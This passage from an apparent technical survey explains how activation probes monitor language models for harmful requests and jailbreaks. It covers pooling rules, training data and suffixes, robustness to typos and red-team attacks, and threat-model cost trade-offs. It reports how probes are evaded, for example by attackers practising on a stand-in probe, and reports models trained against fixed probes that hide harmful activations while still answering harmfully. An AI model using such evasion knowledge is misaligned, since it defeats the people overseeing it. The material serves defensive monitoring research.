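| Rolling means with attention (selected) | 1 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 10.0% | 69.6% |

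The MultiMax version's 3.9% miss rate on red-team attacks was mainly the result of a low threshold, at which it also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. With a stricter threshold, it flags only 3.8% of those prompts but misses 41.5% of the attacks, about as many as the selected probe missed under the original weights. Taking a maximum does help on long attacks, since the version with the stricter threshold still catches nearly all of them. The attention probe fails on those attacks under either weighting.

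The weights also determine which monitor ranks best. Gemini 2.5 Flash returns a yes or no and has no threshold to adjust, so its error rates are the same under both weightings. It has the lowest weighted error when misses have a weight of 5, but the eighth lowest when they have a weight of 1. At a weight of 1, the attention probe has a lower weighted error than Flash, even though it misses 92% of long attacks and Flash misses 6%. A builder who ranks probes by weighted error should also check the individual error rates, because a probe can score well when misses have a low weight even if it misses most attacks of one kind.

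### Long training prompts, random seeds and automated search

The simplest remedy for failures on long prompts is to train on long prompts. This cut the attention probe's misses on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3% and raised its false alarms on long prompts only from 0% to 1.2%. Trained this way, the attention probe had the lowest weighted error of any probe, 2.38%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe.

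Training on long prompts was 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the memory of the processors that train the probe, so the researchers had to keep moving them in and out. Rolling means gave nearly the same result after training on short prompts alone. The saving matters most to a team that retrains its probes often or wants to try thousands of designs. If a service's longest prompts have only a few thousand tokens, training on them directly may be easier.

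Training starts from random weights, and for the more elaborate probes these starting weights affect the result. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points, or seeds, and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on validation data. Compared with a typical seed, this lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, with a median of 0.3. Changing the architecture lowered it far more, from 6.4% for the linear mean probe to about 2.5% for the best design, both with typical seeds.

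For many architectures, the seed chosen on validation data had a much higher test error than the best seed, and for one architecture it did slightly worse than the typical seed. The researchers suggest that a better mix of validation data might help, which is plausible because seeds that perform equally well on familiar prompts can differ on unfamiliar ones.

Variation between seeds also explains why the researchers did not select the probe trained with rolling means and read with MultiMax. It missed fewer red-team attacks and had a slightly lower weighted error than the version they selected, but its results varied much more from seed to seed. When they simulated repeating the whole selection, each of the two versions won about half the time.

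The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search for better designs. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and found MultiMax on its own. Its final design takes both the highest and the lowest values across the tokens, and it performed about as well as the selected probe, which the researchers had designed by hand. However, AlphaEvolve had scored its candidates partly on long prompts, so its final design's good results on those prompts are weaker evidence of generalisation than the selected probe's.

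### Matching the pooling rule to the evidence

Whether taking a maximum helps depends on how the evidence of harm is spread through the text. McKenzie and colleagues, who introduced the attention-free version of rolling means, found that it did worse than attention or the plain mean at detecting high-stakes conversations. Judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation, so a rule that uses only the most alarming passage discards useful context. By contrast, their attention probe's score could fall when a harmful request came after a harmless one, such as a request for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona.

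Kramár and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own tests on public datasets. On 12 tasks where the test data came from the same sources as the training data, the attention probe had a median AUC of 0.975, compared with 0.969 when they applied MultiMax to probes trained with attention. Taking a maximum therefore slightly reduced accuracy on familiar inputs but greatly improved it on inputs much longer than those in training.

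A probe's weights may also work well only with the pooling rule used in training. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests probes fitted to the last token of a text. Scoring every token with the same weights and taking the maximum lowered AUC in all six cases, by up to 0.10. The pooling rule is easy to change after training, as Kramár and colleagues did, but the result is in effect a new probe and needs its own threshold and tests.

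Anthropic's probe averages token scores during training as well as in use. Cunningham and colleagues wanted to stop a response as soon as it became harmful, but their training labels applied only to whole conversations. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to treat the harmless opening of a harmful conversation as harmful. They therefore averaged scores over windows of 16 tokens and weighted each window in training in proportion to exp(z), where z is its average score. Low-scoring windows then have little effect on training. The highest-scoring windows in harmless conversations are the probe's worst false alarms, and their large weights push training to correct them.

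Removing either the averaging or the weighting from the probe let more attacks through, and removing both let through the most. Reading fewer layers also worsened the results. These comparisons used about 7,000 conversations from people trying to break the safeguards, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The full probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. A threshold set on ordinary conversations doesn't control false alarms on hard negatives, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

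In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) attribute such false alarms partly to pooling, because the errors persisted even when the training data included many harmless scientific conversations. They instead average the eight highest-scoring windows, so one technical term can't trigger a flag by itself. In training, they also penalise uneven scores within harmless conversations to discourage isolated spikes.

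They measured results with a form of AUC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and spaces them logarithmically, so that low rates count for more. With probes on Llama-3.1-8B, the test sets made a striking difference:

| Pooling rule | Attacks against ordinary WildChat conversations | Harmful against harmless biology conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling means with attention | 93.4% | 19.6% |
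| Average of the eight highest windows | 96.0% | 68.3% |

The rolling-means probe, which follows the design of Kramár et al., performs very well when the harmless examples are not about biology, but worse when they are. He et al. trained this probe themselves, so the figures do not describe Google's monitor, but they show how much testing on hard negatives can reveal. He et al.'s own rule still produces more false alarms in long professional discussions full of technical terms. It also has no general advantage on the high-stakes datasets of McKenzie et al. On conversations between doctors and patients, for example, the plain mean scored 98.4% and their eight-window average 91.1%.

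Each layer of a model has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both add their output to the running total that most probes read. In the same experiments, He and colleagues got better results by reading one of these outputs directly. For chemical weapons, probes on the feed-forward outputs beat probes on the running total by 7 to 12 points on all three models. For biology, the best choice differed between models, so an engineer should include where the probe reads among the options to test.

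### How many harmless and harmful examples

Harmless examples are usually plentiful, while harmful ones are scarce. Kramár and colleagues trained on 3,175 examples, of which only 41 were conversations that gradually turn malicious, and the selected probe missed 26% of such conversations in the test. Engineers have to decide whether to use all the harmless data or only as much as they have harmful data.

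Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this on spam, a simple stand-in for harmful text. They trained probes on a collection of emails, with either 1,750 harmless emails or as many as there were spam emails, and then also tested them on text messages. These are the effects of using all the harmless emails, averaged over the five best probes:

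| Spam emails in training | Change in recall on emails | Change in recall on text messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | +9.3 points | −3.1 points |
| 50 to 150 | +1.5 points | −5.9 points |

The extra data improved recall at a 1% false positive rate on familiar inputs but reduced it on unfamiliar ones, probably because the probe learned a great deal about harmless emails in particular from 1,750 emails from one source. The losses are modest and come from one pair of datasets, but they suggest collecting harmless examples from many sources before adding more from the same one.

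Doubling the number of spam examples by having a language model write more raised recall by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real ones. Using the language model to increase the number of spam examples 10 or 20 times made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the language model's style.

Class imbalance can also affect the choice of pooling rule. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that attention pooling did consistently worse than mean pooling when the labels were unbalanced. Giving both classes equal weight narrowed the gap without closing it, especially on long replies. Attention pooling has to learn which tokens matter as well as what they indicate, and a few harmful examples may not be enough for both.

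### Adding an instruction for the model

An engineer can also add a prompt to change what the model computes before the probe reads its activations. Tillman and Mossing improved their probes by putting a question after the text, but the model then had to process the text again. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, avoid this by reusing the intermediate results that a model stores as it processes text. They add a short instruction, or suffix, after the user's message, read the activation at the suffix's last token, and then delete the suffix's stored results so that it doesn't affect the reply. The main suffix adds only 29 tokens for the model to process.

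To find out which part of the instruction helps, they compared suffixes of similar length. Some stated an irrelevant fact about the ocean, some asked the model to read the message carefully, and others asked it to classify the message as "malicious" or "benign", with the meaningless labels "A" or "B", or by grammar or length. They trained a linear probe for each suffix and tested it on nine sets of attacks, leaving each set out of training when they tested on it. All nine tests used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison.

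Asking for a classification raised AUC by up to about 4 points. The table gives average changes, in points, compared with no suffix:

| Suffix | Llama: AUC | Llama: recall at 1% FPR | Gemma: AUC | Gemma: recall at 1% FPR | Qwen: AUC | Qwen: recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | −0.4 | −9.1 | +0.6 | +17.3 | +0.8 | +4.7 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | −8.4 | +2.7 | +17.6 | +1.2 | +4.2 |
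| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +19.6 | +3.2 | +24.2 | +0.6 | +4.5 |

The meaningless labels are as good as the real ones by AUC. David and Fomin conclude that asking for a classification improves the ranking, whatever the classes are. This seems broadly right for Llama and Gemma, but it can't be the whole explanation, because on Llama classifying by grammar raised AUC by 2.0 points and classifying by length lowered it by 1.6.

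At 1% FPR, the real labels gave higher recall than "A" and "B" on all nine attack sets for both Llama and Gemma, by an average of 28 points on Llama and about 7 on Gemma. On Qwen, whose probe already ranked prompts well without a suffix, the real labels made almost no difference on average and sometimes lowered recall. On Mosscap, the set of password-extraction attempts, for example, recall fell from 14.9% without a suffix to 0.5% with the real labels.

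Two of the attack sets on Llama show how far ranking and recall at a strict threshold can come apart:

| Suffix | HarmBench: AUC | HarmBench: recall at 1% FPR | AdvBench: AUC | AdvBench: recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.809 | 24.2% | 0.983 | 77.7% |
| Classify as A or B | 0.900 | 4.5% | 0.984 | 36.5% |
| Classify as malicious or benign | 0.911 | 44.8% | 0.996 | 94.4% |

With the labels "A" and "B", AUC on HarmBench rose by 9 points while the probe's recall fell by four-fifths. Most attacks can score above a typical harmless prompt while nearly all score below the top 1% of harmless prompts, as in Tehabsim and colleagues' test on Mistral-7B.

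The bell-curve formula used earlier to convert AUC into recall is also inaccurate here. It predicts recall of 30% for the "A" and "B" suffix on HarmBench and 34% for the suffix with real labels, but actual recall is 4.5% and 44.8%. The formula assumes that both sets of scores have the same bell shape, and recall at a strict threshold depends on the tail of the curve, where that assumption is least reliable.

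David and Fomin say the real labels improve precision. They measured recall, but on the same inputs at a fixed FPR, higher recall means higher precision. For attacks like HarmBench's, a flag at 1% FPR multiplies the odds of an attack by about 45 with the real labels and by 4.5 with "A" and "B". Two probes with nearly the same AUC can therefore differ tenfold in how much a flag raises the odds of an attack. The size of the difference is uncertain because recall at a single strict threshold varies a lot between samples, but the real labels did better on all nine attack sets.

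Suffixes also helped probes that pool over many tokens, raising AUC in 110 of 120 comparisons, but the instruction's content mattered little for these probes. At the main layer tested on each model, the sentence about the ocean raised AUC by about 1.5 points on average, and the request to classify prompts as malicious or benign raised it by 1.7. The best suffix varied with the pooling rule. David and Fomin do not report recall at 1% FPR for these probes, so the real labels may still have an advantage that AUC does not show.

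They also tried describing the attacks in one benchmark more specifically and report, as a preliminary result without figures, that such wording overfits and does not carry over to other kinds of attack. They recommend naming the real classes but keeping the description broad. An engineer should choose between suffixes by recall at a strict threshold rather than by AUC, and include hard negatives among the harmless prompts. David and Fomin's pool consists largely of ordinary chats and instructions, so a probe with a 1% FPR on it could have a much higher FPR on prompts from chemists or security engineers.

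## Testing a probe against people who try to evade it

Nearly all the tests so far use text that nobody wrote to defeat the probe in question. Real attackers may write exactly that, so an engineer should test a probe under rising pressure, from ordinary typing errors up to skilled people who can watch the monitor react. The levels differ in what a person knows about the monitor, what feedback they get, and how many tries they have:

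| Level of pressure | Knowledge of the monitor | Feedback from it | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental noise | None | None | One |
| Known jailbreaks | None | None | A few, all written earlier |
| Skilled people without feedback | Anything from its purpose to a working copy | None | Many, but no chance to learn from the real monitor |
| Skilled people with feedback | The same | They see what it blocks | Many, each informed by the last |

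A good result at one level of testing is weak evidence about the next. Kramár and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which attackers who knew the defence they faced could bypass most existing defences.

### Typing errors

More than 40% of real messages to language models contain typing or grammatical errors, according to a study that David and colleagues cite. They tested how such errors affect a linear probe that reads only the last token of the user's message. They added up to five common errors to each test message, such as a mistyped letter in the last word or a missing full stop. These changed 3.3 characters on average. At 1% FPR, recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed more than five times as many malicious prompts. AUC fell by only half a point. The researchers had already reset the threshold for the messages with errors, so adjusting it further would not have recovered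 the loss.

The model's own behaviour changed much less. A language model compared replies to clean and misspelt prompts and judged that the monitored model had understood both prompts as the same request in 94.6% of 594 pairs. With light errors, 82% to 96% of replies were equivalent, depending on the model and the type of prompt. With errors in every second word, the figure fell to between 50% and 76%, and some replies changed from refusing a malicious request to answering it.

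A typo turns the activation at the mistyped token by about 50 degrees. Some of that is unsurprising, since the token itself is different, but the effect fades quickly. Ten tokens later, the turn is less than 15% of its original size. A probe that reads just after a typo therefore gets a distorted activation, and one that reads a little later gets a nearly normal one. These are the changes in recall at 1% FPR for several designs, in points:

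| Probe | A few errors, mostly near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, mean of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Neural network, mean of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax | −0.5 | −3.9 |
| Linear, last token, trained on typing errors | −3.7 | not tested |
| Linear, read after a fixed suffix | −0.6 | not tested |

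Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network at the same token didn't help (−12.5 points), so the weakness comes from where the probe reads. The suffix in the last row is a neutral 30-token instruction to reflect on the message. As with the suffixes in the previous section, the system deletes the suffix's stored results before the model replies. Adding the suffix removed 95% of the loss and also raised recall on clean messages to 99.3%.

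On datasets left out of training, however, there is no sign that the suffix makes this probe less sensitive to typing errors. They lowered recall by 4.5 points with the suffix and 3.5 points without it. The suffix did raise recall on clean messages, from 38.9% to 47.2%.

Zenity Labs' plain-language account, *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, argues that robustness to typos and robustness to attacks aren't separate categories. That seems right, since anyone can make typos on purpose without knowing anything about the probe.

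### Known jailbreaks

Published jailbreaks are the cheapest test that involves deliberate disguise, and they were enough to raise the plain Gemini probe's miss rate about fivefold.

In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with two publicly available text classifiers, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. They applied four kinds of known jailbreak to harmful prompts and counted only the attempts that drew a harmful answer from the monitored model, Qwen2.5-7B. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe missed 33% to 86% of these answers, depending on the kind of jailbreak, compared with 64% to 90% for Llama Guard and 39% to 88% for Qwen3Guard. The probe had the lowest miss rate on two of the four kinds.

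### Skilled people who had not seen the probe

Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's probe on roughly 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, in which people try to break a system so that its owner can fix it. They included only exchanges from people whose work had never been used as training data. This is stricter than holding out random exchanges, because one person's attempts often resemble each other. The exchanges were set in advance, so nobody could adapt their attempts to this probe.

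The training method outlined in the previous section averages scores over 16-token windows and gives high-scoring windows more weight. In symbols, if zₜ is the probe's score at token t, then

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

loss = Σ wₜ·ℓₜ, where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ), summed over all windows s.

Here ℓₜ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction: minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe assigns, at window t, to the correct label. Suppose an exchange has eleven windows, ten with a score of −3 (harmless) and one with a score of 3 (harmful). The loss then depends on the label and the weighting as follows:

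| Exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the weights above |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, after a harmless opening | 2.78 | 0.12 |
| Harmless, with one false alarm | 0.32 | 2.98 |

The weighting makes the loss on the harmful exchange about 23 times smaller and the loss on the false alarm about nine times larger. False alarms should be penalized more heavily because a single flag stops the rest of the reply. Training on the highest score so far worked less well, as did much shorter or longer windows. Using more than a quarter of the available training data brought no improvement. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead of the 16-token average, which requires storing only one number.

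A language model graded the answers against a list of key facts. An attack succeeded if the answer was harmful and the probe never raised a flag. The researchers acknowledge that the results may understate how much harmful content got through, because an answer counted as stopped even if it revealed dangerous details before the probe raised a flag.

The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks at a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, almost matching a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It did better than a second text classifier about a third the size of the first.

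Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone. Averaging the two text classifiers' scores helped only modestly. This seems to be because the probe makes different mistakes. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two text classifiers did, even though all three learned from similar data. The researchers chose the averaging weights on the test set, which can inflate results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

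### Are probes harder to evade than text classifiers?

In 2024 *Activation Monitoring* claimed that probes withstand adversarial pressure better than text classifiers, whatever access the attacker has, and that the two make uncorrelated errors. Anthropic's results don't support the first claim, because the probe roughly matched the text classifiers. They support a weaker version of the second, because the probe's errors were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' errors were with each other. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found that text monitors outperformed four probes on complete responses, with AUCs of 0.995 and 0.996 compared with 0.965 to 0.982.

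Inputs optimised directly against probes have defeated every kind of probe tested so far. Aremu and colleagues measured how much of that success survives when attackers can't reach the real monitor and have to practise on a copy. They ran one automated attack in two versions. One looked only for harmful answers, and the other also consulted a stand-in for the monitor and kept only what evaded it. The figures are shares of harmful answers that the real monitor missed at 1% FPR:

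| Monitor | Attack without practice | Attack after practice on a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Plain probe | 75% | 93% |
| Probe-like monitor with a secret key | 68% | 37% |

The probe beat both text classifiers when the attacker had not practised, as the 2024 claim would predict, but it was the worst of the four when the attacker had. The attacker's independently trained probe used nearly the same direction in activation space, so whatever evaded one probe usually evaded the other. The comparison is a little unfair to the probe, because the attacker practised on a smaller version of Qwen3Guard for both text classifiers. Anyone can download the full classifiers, and whatever evades an exact copy also evades the original.

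The monitor with a secret key is the researchers' own proposal. They draw a random direction from the key, then fine-tune the monitored model so that harmful answers push its activations towards that direction. An attacker can build a monitor of the same kind but has to guess the key. The 37% in the table understates the risk, because an attacker who skips the practice evades the monitor 68% of the time. That is still well below the plain probe's 93%. The fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on seven standard benchmarks by at most 2.2 points.

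Attackers can practice this way only if they have access to the monitored model's activations. This is a serious threat to a service that runs a model anyone can download. Outsiders have no direct access to the activations of a closed model such as Claude or Gemini, so the 93% figure doesn't apply to probes on those models.

### Why average recall misleads

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of attempts, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through. Someone who makes 100 attempts then has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. If the first flag closes the account, the first attempt has to work, so an attacker with one account succeeds about 1% of the time. An attacker who can open 100 accounts again has a 63% chance. At the same recall, a persistent attacker's chance of success therefore depends on whether a flag prevents further attempts.

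Real attempts are correlated, because people reuse their methods. Suppose 1% of attackers have a method that works 90% of the time, and everyone else gets through 0.1% of the time. Average recall is still 99%, but the other figures change:

| Outcome | Independent attempts | Reused methods |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in 100 tries | 63% | 10% |
| Success on the first try | 1% | 1% |
| Another success straight after a first-try success | 1% | 81% |
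| Eight successes before any flag | 1 in 10¹⁶ | about 1 in 230 |

Correlation makes it less likely that a given person ever succeeds, but a person who does succeed can usually continue. Closing the account at the first flag does little to stop someone with a working method, who gets nine answers on average before being flagged. If they share the method, the proportion of attackers who have it can quickly rise well above 1%.

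Someone who sees what the monitor blocks can improve with each try, so the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds may be higher than 63%. Someone who has practised on a copy of the monitor may have a high chance of succeeding on the first try, in which case closing the account afterwards comes too late. Aremu and colleagues assume a monitor that never reveals its decisions, so attackers can't learn from it. A monitor that blocks replies stops the harm at once, but it shows attackers what it detects.

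Average recall also depends on who took part in the test. A thousand clumsy attempts raise it without making the probe any harder for an expert to evade. It is more useful to measure how long skilled people need to find a working method, how many distinct methods they find, and how many different questions each method works on.

### Skilled people who see what the monitor blocks

Cunningham and colleagues used measures like these to test their finished system, in which the probe passes suspicious exchanges to a Haiku classifier. Participants tried to get the protected model to answer eight questions about weapons, for rewards of up to $35,000. They could make repeated attempts and see the model's responses. A "high-risk vulnerability" was a method that got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as complete as an unprotected model's answer. Participants made about 198,000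 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

The researchers had tested three earlier systems in a similar way:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
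| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The system with the probe has the lowest rate, but one discovery is too few for a firm ranking. If discoveries were independent, a system as weak as the one in the top row would have about a 12% chance of yielding at most one discovery in 198,000 attempts, and a system like the two in the middle rows would have a nearly 50% chance. The researchers also changed the rewards and half the questions between the earlier and later tests. A cautious reading is that a system with a probe held up about as well as the more expensive systems before it. We can't tell from this test how well the probe would have done alone.

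A bounty also tests a system only against the people who take part. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the system with two text classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme later found several, with substantial effort and automated tools. The researchers also learned that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, so these tests have to run on the complete system that people will use.

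### Retraining on the attacks found

The obvious response to a successful attack is to add it to the training data, which works well against similar attacks. David and colleagues trained their probe on random combinations of typing errors and recovered 8.4 of the 12 points of lost recall, without reducing recall on clean messages. Some weaknesses remained, as recall ranged from 93.8% to 98.0% across individual kinds of error that the probe had trained on.

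*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports larger gains from training the model itself to resist jailbreaks. On Qwen3-8B, a fixed set of jailbreaks succeeded on 62.6% of new requests before the training and on none afterwards. On Gemma-4-E4B, success fell from 73.5% to 11.2%. These jailbreaks were not written in response to the training. In a harder test, the researchers train a new automated attacker against each defended model, using 15 requests, and try it on 85 others. A builder can test a retrained probe in the same way, since attacks on the old probe can't show whether new attacks on the retrained one are just as easy to find.

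Retraining on similar data may also leave a probe's direction nearly unchanged, as in Aremu and colleagues' test, so an attacker's copy of the old probe remains useful. The new examples have to contradict the cue that the attack exploited. For instance, if the probe missed harmful requests because they were politely worded, the training data needs both harmful and harmless polite requests, or the probe may start flagging politeness.

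An operator can retrain a probe only on attacks that someone has noticed, and the probe doesn't flag the ones that succeed. Red-teaming and a second monitor that makes different errors can each supply some of the missing examples. It helps to keep every attack by some participants out of the new training set, so that the next test includes methods the probe hasn't learned.

### Training the monitored model while its probes are updated

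*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) uses probes to change the monitored model. At each step, the model writes replies, probes score its activations, and training adjusts the model to lower those scores. A penalty discourages changes to its answers on ordinary tasks. The researchers then either leave the probes fixed or refit them to the changed model, using the same labelled examples as before.

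Training against a fixed probe is a severe test of that probe, because the training algorithm uses the probe's exact weights and gets feedback at every step. The fixed probes failed this test: the models' activations moved to the harmless side of the boundary, while the models' harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refitting the probes after every step greatly reduced harmful answers. In a separate honesty experiment, Qwen3-14B was tested on whether it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Its score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, and to 0.75 with several at once.

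The safer models almost never refused outright. They often gave broken text or treated a dangerous request as innocent, such as answering a question about a bomb with a cooking recipe. The original models had either never been trained to refuse or had that training removed, so the results may differ for ordinary chat models. The researchers tested the safer models only against attacks that were not adapted to the new training, and they describe the results as a proof of concept.

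Some critics, such as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, argue that developers should never train a model against the tools they use to inspect it, because it may learn to evade them. The results with fixed probes support this concern. But when the researchers trained new probes on the models that had been trained against updated probes, the new probes detected harmful replies with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, AUC stayed at 0.98 to 0.99. The new probes were tested on examples similar to their training data, so recall at a strict threshold could still have fallen on unfamiliar inputs. An operator who trains a model this way should fit a new monitoring probe afterwards, set a new threshold, and repeat the tests on datasets left out of training and with new attackers.

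## Deciding from the threat model how much precision to give up

Tests give an engineer a false positive rate (FPR) and several miss rates for each probe. To choose between probes, the engineer also needs a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they know, how often they can try, and how much harm a successful attack would do. Two operators with identical test results can rightly choose different probes if they face different attackers.

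### Adding up the cost of errors

Let *a* be the share of attacks that are novel, meaning unlike the training data, whether by accident or by design. The expected cost of a probe's errors is

cost = H × FPR × F + M × [(1 − a) × f + a × n] × C.

Here H is the number of harmless conversations, M the number of malicious ones, F the cost of a false alarm and C the cost of a missed attack. The probe misses a share f of familiar attacks and a share n of novel ones.

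Take one million conversations, 100 of them malicious, and two invented probes. Probe A has an FPR of 0.1% and misses 5% of familiar attacks and 60% of novel ones. Probe B has an FPR of 0.5% and misses 15% and 25%. A raises about 1,000 false alarms and B about 5,000. The number of missed attacks depends on *a*:

| Share of attacks that are novel | Missed by A | Missed by B | B is worth choosing if a miss costs more than |
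|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5 | 16 | (never) |
| 30% | 21.5 | 18 | 1,143 false alarms |
| 50% | 32.5 | 20 | 320 false alarms |
| 80% | 49 | 23 | 154 false alarms |
| 100% | 60 | 25 | 114 false alarms |

When *a* is 10%, A misses fewer attacks and raises fewer false alarms, so it is the better choice however the two errors are weighted. At 80%, B stops 26 more attacks but raises about 4,000 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is over 154 times as bad as a false alarm. B misses fewer attacks than A only when *a* exceeds 22%, and just above that point B is justified only if a miss is very many times as bad as a false alarm.

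At 80%, choosing B cuts precision from 4.9% to 1.5%. About one in 155 of the extra flags is an attack, so they are worth having if stopping one attack makes up for 154 false alarms. An operator who insisted on a precision of at least 3% would ignore this comparison and reject B, however much harm a missed attack would do.

Nobody knows these costs exactly, but a rough ratio is often enough. If a false alarm wastes $5 of someone's time, the break-even cost of a miss is about $770. A missed spam message costs far less than that, while a missed request with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to $10 billion in damage has an expected cost of $10,000.

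A miss should be weighted only by the harm that a flag would have prevented. If the model refuses the request anyway, a miss does no harm. A late flag may be as bad as no flag, since nobody can recall stolen data. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore credits a monitor of AI agents only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. That interval had a median length of two messages when the harmful instruction arrived inside a tool's output.

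Pramod and colleagues also use a different decision rule, in which they set a limit on the false-alarm rate and look for the monitor that catches the most within it. This suits an operator whose reviewers can handle only so many flags, but choosing the limit still means deciding how much a miss matters. Their limit of 10% would allow nearly 100,000 false alarms in the example above.

False alarms burden operators every day, while missed attacks do harm only when someone attacks, so a few months without attacks can make a high alarm threshold look better than it is. In *ADAPTD* (2026), a study of automated defence against network intruders, lower thresholds led to faster evictions and lower costs during an attack, but to more wrongful evictions and higher costs when there was none.

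### Comparing the probes at the same false positive rate

The example so far is unfair to A, because B flags five times as many harmless conversations. Lowering A's threshold until it also has an FPR of 0.5% would catch more attacks without any new probe. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the two probes would perform as follows at each setting:

| Probe | FPR | Missed if 10% of attacks are novel | Missed if 80% are novel |
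|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 10.5 | 49 |
| A | 0.5% | 5 | 32 |
| B | 0.1% | 31 | 41 |
| B | 0.5% | 16 | 23 |

If 80% of attacks are novel, the lower threshold accounts for 17 of the 26 extra attacks that B stops, and the better probe accounts for the other 9. B is still the right choice in that case, since it misses fewer attacks than A at either FPR. But at an FPR of 0.5%, B now beats A only when *a* exceeds 48%, rather than 22%. An operator who expects 30% of attacks to be novel and can tolerate 5,000 false alarms should keep A and lower its threshold.

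An operator should measure these figures on real data rather than rely on the formula.

### How attackers respond to a monitor

The share of novel attacks depends partly on the monitor. Suppose an operator finds that 10% of past attacks were novel and installs probe A at its original threshold. A blocks 85.5 of the 90 familiar attacks. If half of the blocked attackers return with something new, there are now 143 attempts, 37% of them novel, and A misses 36. B would miss 26 if attackers behaved the same way. A looked better on past traffic, but once attackers react, B is the better choice if a miss is worse than about 380 false alarms.

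Past traffic also understates *a* because the operator sees mainly the attacks that the monitor caught. If 10 of every 100 attacks are novel, A catches on average 85.5 familiar attacks and 4 novel ones, so novel attacks make up only 4.5% of the attacks in its log. Random checks of unflagged conversations do little to correct this because missed attacks are so rare. If A misses 49 attacks in a million conversations, a sample of 10,000 unflagged ones contains an average of about 0.5 attacks. Red-teaming, a second monitor and reports from outsiders are more likely to find the missing cases. Test sets have a similar bias. Pramod and colleagues warn that results on their own benchmark probably overestimate safety because real adversaries can always be more inventive.

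Attempts to improve precision can give attackers new ways to evade detection. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examines the rules that security teams use to detect intrusions on computer networks. When a rule raises too many false alarms, the team adds an exclusion, for instance for a legitimate backup program that behaves like an intruder. Of the exclusions that refer to a file's name or location, 33.0% specify a protected location, where an attacker would need special privileges to write files. Another 64.1% depend only on something an attacker can easily copy, such as the file's name.

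A probe can learn similar exclusions from its training data. If its developers reduce false alarms by adding many harmless questions from students, it may learn to score requests as safe when they mention a university course. Before accepting such a fix, the developers should ask how hard it would be for an attacker to imitate the harmless group, and test the probe on attacks that do.

How far to raise *a* above its past value depends on who the attackers are. People who break a rule through carelessness won't study the monitor, so past traffic gives a fair idea of what they will send. A determined group will look for whatever the probe misses most, so it is safer to plan for an *a* near 100%, where A misses 60 attacks and B misses 25.

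### Conditions that favour robustness or precision

Most features of a threat model matter because they change one of the terms in the cost formula:

| Condition | Effect | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Severe or irreversible harm | Each miss costs more | Robustness |
| Motivated attackers | More attacks are novel | Robustness |
| Repeated tries | Attackers have time to find what the probe misses | Robustness |
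| Visible feedback | Attackers learn from each flag | Robustness |
| Cheap follow-up of flags | Each false alarm costs less | Robustness |
| Mostly careless misuse | Few attacks are novel | Precision |
| Automatic blocking | Each false alarm falls directly on a user | Precision |
| Scarce reviewers | False alarms crowd out real ones | Precision |
| Legitimate work that resembles attacks | False alarms concentrate on people doing useful work | Precision |

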